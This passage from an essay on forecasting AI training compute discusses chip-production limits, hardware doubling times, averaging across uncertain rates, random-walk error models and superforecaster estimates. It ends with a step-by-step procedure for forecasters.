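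The method makes some limits on growth easier to see. According to the same reader, AI used 5% to 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the main manufacturer of AI chips. If that share grew 1.65-fold a year, AI would use all of this capacity within five or six years, and further growth would require new factories. The share of the world's AI capacity that one training run uses also cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, while compute for frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year. At those rates, the largest run's share nearly doubles every year. If the largest run used 1% of the world's AI capacity, the largest run seven years later would need all of it.

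After these one-time gains, the reader expected area to grow 1.3-fold a year and speed per unit of area to grow 1.2-fold, or about 1.55-fold together. Nesov had reached the same total by assuming that spending would grow 1.1-fold a year and operations per dollar 1.4-fold. Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures adopted the figure in May 2025. He expected training compute to grow 4.5-fold a year through 2027 and the rate to fall to 1.55-fold between 2028 and 2031.

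Leaving out prices does avoid the error of counting a price cut as growth in compute. Suppose Nvidia halves its prices while every advanced chip factory is already running at full capacity. Operations per dollar double, so a forecast based on dollars shows twice as much compute, but the factories make no more chips than before. The chip-output method correctly shows no increase from the price cut.

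Profit margins still matter when factories can expand, because lower prices raise demand, which affects how much chip area manufacturers produce and how much of it one developer can buy. The forecaster has to predict both, and misjudging margins can distort either prediction. Nesov also doubted that one company's share of world production is a useful anchor, because a company's budget depends on its own revenue. The method therefore works best as a check on whether a dollar forecast requires more chips than factories could make.

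This check shows that the two forecasts of 1.55-fold growth imply different prices for chip area. If operations per dollar grow 1.4-fold a year and speed per unit of area grows only 1.2-fold, a dollar must buy about 17% more chip area every year. From 2028 to 2045, the price of chip area would fall by a factor of 14. A seller with a 75% margin could cut its price by a factor of four by giving up all its profit, and lower manufacturing costs would have to provide the remaining factor of 3.4. Nesov expected no fall in the cost of chip area, because advanced chips are becoming more complicated to make.

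A later comment on his essay gives a more consistent forecast to 2045, assuming nobody develops AGI before then. In this forecast, speed per unit of area grows 1.25-fold a year, manufacturing gets about 5% cheaper a year, and shrinking Nvidia margins add a one-time factor of four. Together these give roughly 1.4-fold growth a year in operations per dollar. Without the change in margins, growth is 1.31-fold a year, so operations per dollar double every 2.5 years.

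Even the factor of four applies only to the price of Nvidia's hardware. Nesov replied with figures from SemiAnalysis, in which this hardware accounts for $22 billion of the roughly $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Cutting its price to a quarter would reduce the total to $33.5 billion, so a dollar spent on the whole data centre would buy only 1.5 times as much computation.

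## How to carry uncertainty about the doubling time into a long-range forecast

A long-range forecast should use many possible doubling times instead of one and report how widely the resulting dates vary. Cotra's model uses a single value. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, who had co-written the study of 470 GPUs, called her model overconfident and objected that it treats the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time".

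Using a single, constant doubling time ignores both uncertainty about today's rate and the chance that the rate will change. These omissions are easy to miss because Cotra uses a wide distribution for the amount of compute that transformative AI would need. Her final probabilities therefore look suitably uncertain, although none of their spread comes from hardware progress.

Hobbhahn's own version of the model used fixed doubling times of 2.5 years in an aggressive case, 2.8 years in his best guess and 3 years in his personal view. He then widened his personal forecast by judgment to make up for the missing uncertainty. In December 2023 he withdrew his argument for slower hardware progress because it relied on FP32 speeds, while AI developers mostly use shorter number formats and tensor cores. All three of his doubling times are longer than the two years that Del Sozzo and colleagues later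 found for 16-bit arithmetic, so a distribution that covered only 2.5 to 3 years would also have excluded their figure.

### The case for a fixed value

A fixed doubling time is easier to check than a distribution. A reader can replace 2.5 years with 3.5 in Cotra's public spreadsheet and see how the forecast changes. With a distribution, the reader also has to check the tails, because two forecasters can agree on a median of 2.5 years and still disagree about whether there is a 5% chance of much faster progress.

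*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests that distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. The analysis could have done this only if the distributions had been wide enough. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve compute requirements every 2 to 3.5 years, but Epoch AI's figures show a threefold gain each year, which means a halving every 0.63 years. Even a range of 1 to 7 years, from half her lowest value to twice her highest, would have excluded that rate.

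A forecaster can publish both versions. The fixed one lets readers follow the arithmetic, and the one with distributions supplies the probabilities.

### Four sources of uncertainty

The table gives an example of each source and the ratio between the highest and lowest hardware efficiency that it implies after 30 years.

| Source | Example | Ratio after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the fitted line | 2.24 to 2.72 years, the 95% interval for 470 GPUs | 5 |
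| Choice of measure and period | 2.0 years for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in FP16, 3.7 years for GPUs in FP32 after 2015 | 120 |
| Future change of rate | 2.5 years throughout, or 2.5 years for a decade and 3.5 years after that | 5 |
| Starting level | Cotra's revision of her 2025 level | 9.5 |

The interval from a log-linear fit covers only the slope, so it leaves out any error in the starting level, which does not affect the slope. Every resample uses the same number format, kind of price and years, so the interval also cannot show how fast 16-bit computation got cheaper for large buyers, or whether the trend will last.

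More data of the same kind can therefore make a forecast seem more certain than it is. Four times as many independent chips would make the interval for the slope about half as wide but leave the other three uncertainties unchanged.

The choice of measure has the largest effect in the table, but it is partly a matter of definition. A forecaster who specifies 16-bit training by large developers can give little weight to FP32 trends, but will still be uncertain about which years to use and which formats developers will adopt.

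### Averaging two doubling times

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to doubling times of 2.5 and 3.5 years. After 30 years, hardware efficiency has risen 4,096-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years and about 380-fold if it doubles every 3.5 years. The average forecast depends on which quantity the forecaster averages. In the table, a thousandfold gain means exactly ten doublings.

| Quantity averaged | Equivalent doubling time | Gain after 30 years | Years to a thousandfold gain |
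|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | 3 years | 1,024-fold | 30 |
| Growth rates, in doublings per year | 2.92 years | about 1,250-fold | 29.2 |
| Gains | 2.70 years, measured at year 30 | about 2,240-fold | 27.1 |

Averaging the growth rates gives the geometric mean of the two gains, because rates add on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the gains gives a much higher figure after three decades, because the fast path then accounts for more than 90% of the total. The gap between the two averages widens with time, and the curve of average gains accelerates even though both paths have constant doubling times. The average gain corresponds to a doubling time of 2.83 years over one decade, 2.70 over three and 2.63 over five.

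A small chance of very fast progress can dominate the average gain. If the forecaster gives 5% of the weight to a doubling time of 1.5 years, taking it equally from 2.5 and 3.5 years, the average gain after 30 years rises from about 2,240-fold to about 55,000-fold. The average is useful if the benefit of computation is proportional to its quantity, but it describes a typical future poorly.

When forecasting dates, it is safest to calculate a date for each doubling time before combining the results. A milestone that requires a thousandfold gain in hardware efficiency arrives after 25 years with a doubling time of 2.5 years and after 35 years with one of 3.5 years. The mean is 30 years, the same as with a doubling time of 3 years. But a forecast that uses only the 3-year doubling time puts all the probability on year 30, while one that combines the two dates gives a 50% chance by year 25, which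 doesn't rise until year 35. A real forecast would use many doubling times, so the probability would rise smoothly instead of in steps.

When the model includes spending, algorithms or a ceiling, the milestone date is no longer proportional to the doubling time, so the average doubling time does not give the mean date. If some paths never reach the milestone, there is no mean date, but the forecaster can still report the probability of reaching it by any given year.

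Epoch AI's 2022 simulation of training compute gave a median date of August 2046 for reaching about 10^34.4 FLOP, the middle of Cotra's estimates for transformative AI. The 95% interval ran from June 2039 to July 2060, or from about seven years before the median to about fourteen years after it. Forecasts of dates are often lopsided like this because a path that is behind on compute is usually also growing slowly, so it takes longer to catch up.

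### A forecast that becomes less certain with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a method for calculating how uncertain a technology forecast should be. It describes the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when a technology gets cheaper, and the shock is a random number with a standard deviation of K. The basic version assumes that μ and K stay constant and the shocks are independent and normally distributed. It also assumes that every technology follows the same kind of process, each with its own μ and K.

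In a log-linear fit, a bad year is a temporary departure from the line, whereas in a random walk its effect is permanent because the next year starts from the new price. For example, H100 rents rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. A log-linear forecast would show rents returning to the old trend, while a random walk would raise every later forecast by the same proportion. If the shortage behind the rise is partly temporary, the best forecast is between the two.

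To forecast h years ahead from m past yearly changes, one multiplies the average change by h and adds it to the latest log cost. The variance of the error is

K² × (h + h²/m)

The term h comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The term h²/m comes from the error in the estimate of μ, which recurs in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data series. With 18 years of data and a 30-year horizon, h is 30 and h²/m is 50, so uncertainty about the trend matters more than future shocks. If the forecaster must also estimate K from a short series, the errors follow Student's t distribution, which makes large errors more likely than the normal distribution does.

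The estimate of μ is the average of the yearly changes, which depends only on the first and last prices, so an unusual price at either end distorts the trend.

### Testing the method and applying it to chips

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, hard drives, solar panels and many chemicals. Starting from different past years, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast the costs that followed, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce.

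Allowing part of each shock to carry over into the next year can explain the larger errors. A carry-over of 0.63 matched the errors well, and at long horizons it nearly doubles the variance. Estimates from the individual series were lower, at about 0.25, so the higher value may partly reflect other problems, such as changes in the underlying trend.

This example uses a trend of one doubling every 2.5 years over 18 years, which is close to the record for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in FP32. The yearly noise K should ideally come from the same price series, but Farmer and Lafond's results give a rough substitute. They found that technologies that improve faster have noisier costs, with K about equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. A 2.5-year doubling time is a yearly fall of 0.277 in log cost, so K is about 0.23, or a typical yearly shock of about a quarter of the price.

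| Years ahead | Median gain | 90% range, independent shocks | 90% range, carry-over of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16-fold | 3.6 to 71 | 2.2 to 120 |
| 20 | 256-fold | 22 to 3,000 | 9 to 7,100 |
| 30 | 4,096-fold | 140 to 120,000 | 42 to 400,000 |

With carry-over, the 30-year range corresponds to average doubling times of 1.6 to 5.6 years. The same calculation gives about a 20% chance that the doubling time will average more than 3.5 years over the next 30 years, even though the past trend was 2.5. A forecaster who accepts the 2.5-year measurement therefore still has good reason to include a 3.5-year doubling time.

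These ranges depend heavily on K. If computation were half as noisy, the 30-year range would narrow to average doubling times between 2.0 and 3.5 years. The mean gain is even more sensitive to K than the range is. With carry-over and the original K, it is about 200,000-fold after 30 years, about 49 times the median. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost, partly because this does not require estimating the variance.

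Their sample also favours technologies that kept improving, because they started with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear power. The measured errors include past breaks in trend, but a 30- or 50-year range assumes that errors keep growing in the same way beyond the 20 years they tested. At horizons beyond 11 years, they found some evidence that technologies improved more slowly than predicted, though few series were long enough to test this. The lower half of the range is therefore probably somewhat more likely than the formula implies.

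### Changing rates, ceilings and spending

The random walk assumes that the average rate never changes, but a forecaster with engineering reasons to expect a change can include it. For example, shorter number formats might keep the doubling time at 2.0 years for five more years before it lengthens to 3.5. The gain after 30 years would be about 800-fold, equivalent to a steady doubling time of 3.1 years. Rapid improvement in recent measurements is therefore compatible with a long-range forecast of slower improvement.

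If no particular change in the rate seems likely, a forecast can model the rate itself as a random walk. Suppose that after ten years the rate has typically moved by the difference between doubling times of 2.5 and 3 years. This adds a standard deviation of about 0.4 doublings to the total gain after 10 years, 2 after 30 years and 4.3 after 50. The random walk in the table already has a standard deviation of about 4 doublings after 30 years, and adding the changing rate raises it to 4.5. Changes in the rate therefore matter most in the longest forecasts. This may count some of the uncertainty twice, because the carry-over of 0.63 comes from forecast errors that include past changes in trend.

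A ceiling on hardware efficiency mainly removes the fastest outcomes. The 400,000-fold gain at the top of the 30-year range is four times the 100,000-fold gain that *GATE* allows by default. If the ceiling were only ten doublings above the starting level, efficiency growing at a constant rate would reach it after 25 years with a 2.5-year doubling time and after 35 years with a 3.5-year one. From then on, only the height of the ceiling would determine the result. A fifty-year forecast should therefore treat the ceiling as uncertain too.

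Hardware progress and spending also affect each other. On a logarithmic scale,

variance of compute = σ_h² + σ_s² + 2ρσ_hσ_s

where σ_h and σ_s are the standard deviations of hardware efficiency and spending, and ρ is their correlation. If each has a standard deviation of 4 doublings after 30 years, compute has one of 5.7 doublings when they are independent. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 6.9, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 4.

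Whether high spending goes with better or worse value for money probably depends on the horizon. Over a year or two, it may go with worse value, because a sudden spending boom can cause shortages that raise prices, as in 2026. Over decades, high spending pays for research and larger factories, which should make computation cheaper.

An experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, is one way to model the long-run link between spending and hardware progress. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) extended the study of forecast errors to these curves. The forecaster chooses a path for spending, then calculates how much hardware it would produce and how far costs would fall, so a slump in spending automatically slows projected hardware progress.

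Historical data are little help in choosing between a curve that ties cost to time and one that ties it to production. An earlier comparison cited by Farmer and Lafond found that the two forecast costs about equally well. Production grew exponentially for most of the technologies studied, and under exponential growth a cost that falls with production also falls steadily with time. The curves give different forecasts only when production growth changes, as it does in a forecast that includes a spending slowdown.

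### What the tournament's forecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a judgment-based forecast of compute prices. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) and 89 experts in existential risk or related fields. One question asked for the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Just over 30 superforecasters answered it.

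Nobody in the tournament forecast a doubling time. Hadshar inferred one from the median prices for 2024 and 2050:

doubling time = 26 years ÷ log₂(price in 2024 ÷ price in 2050)

The median price forecasts imply a doubling time of 4.1 years, or about an 81-fold fall in price between 2024 and 2050. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time would give a fall of about 1,350-fold. The forecasters' low and high prices give doubling times of 2.6 to 7.5 years, where one end of the range uses the low prices for both dates and the other uses the high prices for both. This range is not a true 90% interval for the doubling time, because calculating one would require knowing how each forecaster's uncertainty about the 2024 price was related to their uncertainty about the 2050 price.

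Much of the gap with Cotra arises because the tournament question covered any widely used processor, whereas Cotra expected a one-time sixfold gain from specialising chips for AI. If the superforecasters' figure includes none of that gain, adding it would raise the figure from 81-fold to about 490-fold, or a doubling every 2.9 years. Cotra also put more weight on new technologies such as optical computing.

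A more basic problem is that some forecasts relied on faulty data. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had done so, mostly by using an outdated Wikipedia article, and some predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than those already available. The median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, while Epoch AI estimated that the best hardware had already reached 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023.

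An error in the first price also changes the inferred rate. The median forecast for 2050 works out to about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar. Hardware efficiency would need to double only every 7.2 years to reach that from Epoch AI's 2023 level, if both figures assume the same chip lifetime. The superforecasters probably did not expect such slow progress. A reader who wants to use their expected rate should keep the 4.1-year doubling time and start from a better estimate of the current level.

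Later data do not support the superforecasters' doubling time of 4.1 years for AI chips. Operations per dollar doubled every 1.7 years for the chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025, and even the upper end of that estimate, 2.3 years, is below the tournament range. The 4.1-year figure is much closer to the 3.7-year doubling time that Coyle and Hampton found for FP32 after 2015. But three years of data cannot refute a forecast for 2050, because progress could slow later.

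With the superforecasters' median inputs for hardware, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance that developers could afford the compute for transformative AI by 2050, compared with 46% in her original version. The slower hardware rate contributed to this drop, but spending contributed most, because the superforecasters expected it to double every 8.4 years instead of every 2.5. Hadshar's range for the 2050 probability, 7% to 32%, comes from setting all three inputs to their favourable or unfavourable values at once. If the inputs were independent, they would all take such values together much less often than a 90% range would imply.

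The superforecasters' record on AI is another reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred. But they were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which they expected to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was. Individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy, but there was no evidence that it beat the algorithm either. For compute prices, this favours starting from measured trends and using expert judgment to decide how far to depart from them.

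### A procedure for forecasters

1. **Define the quantity.** State the buyer, the number format and the kind of price, and use them consistently for the starting level, the rate and the ceiling.
2. **Give the starting level a range.** Base it on recent prices and achieved speeds, and include the uncertainty about discounts and utilisation.
3. **Choose several doubling times and weight them.** Include only measurements that fit the definition, and write down the weights before looking at the resulting dates.
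4. **Add uncertainty that grows with time.** Use the random-walk formula with noise estimated from yearly prices. It already allows for an imprecise trend, so do not add the interval from a log-linear fit on top.
5. **Model changes of rate and the ceiling.** Tie any change to a cause, such as the end of gains from shorter formats, and vary the ceiling as well as the way growth slows near it.
6. **Simulate spending and hardware together.** Try at least one version in which they are independent and one in which a spending slump slows hardware progress.
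7. **Calculate a date on every path.** Report the probability of reaching the milestone by several different years, including the share of paths that never reach it.
8. **Hold each input at its middle value in turn.** The input whose removal narrows the range of dates most is the one that deserves more research.
9. **Test the method on the past.** Run it with only the data available in 2010 or 2015, and check how often later prices fell inside its ranges.

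This example uses illustrative weights to show what the core of the procedure adds, leaving out shocks, ceilings and spending. Suppose a milestone requires a thousandfold gain over the estimated hardware level of 2025. The forecaster gives equal weight to doubling times of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5 years. The 2025 estimate has a 50% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being three times too low and a 25% chance of being three times too high.

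| Year | Chance of having reached the milestone |
|---|---|
| 2045 | 25% |
| 2050 | 58% |
| 2055 | 75% |
| 2060 | 92% |

If the doubling time is fixed at 2.5 years and the starting level is also fixed, the forecast gives a single date for the milestone, 2050. The date ranges from 2046 to 2054 if only the starting level varies, and from 2045 to 2060 if only the doubling time varies. In this example, the forecaster would therefore learn more from further research on the doubling time.
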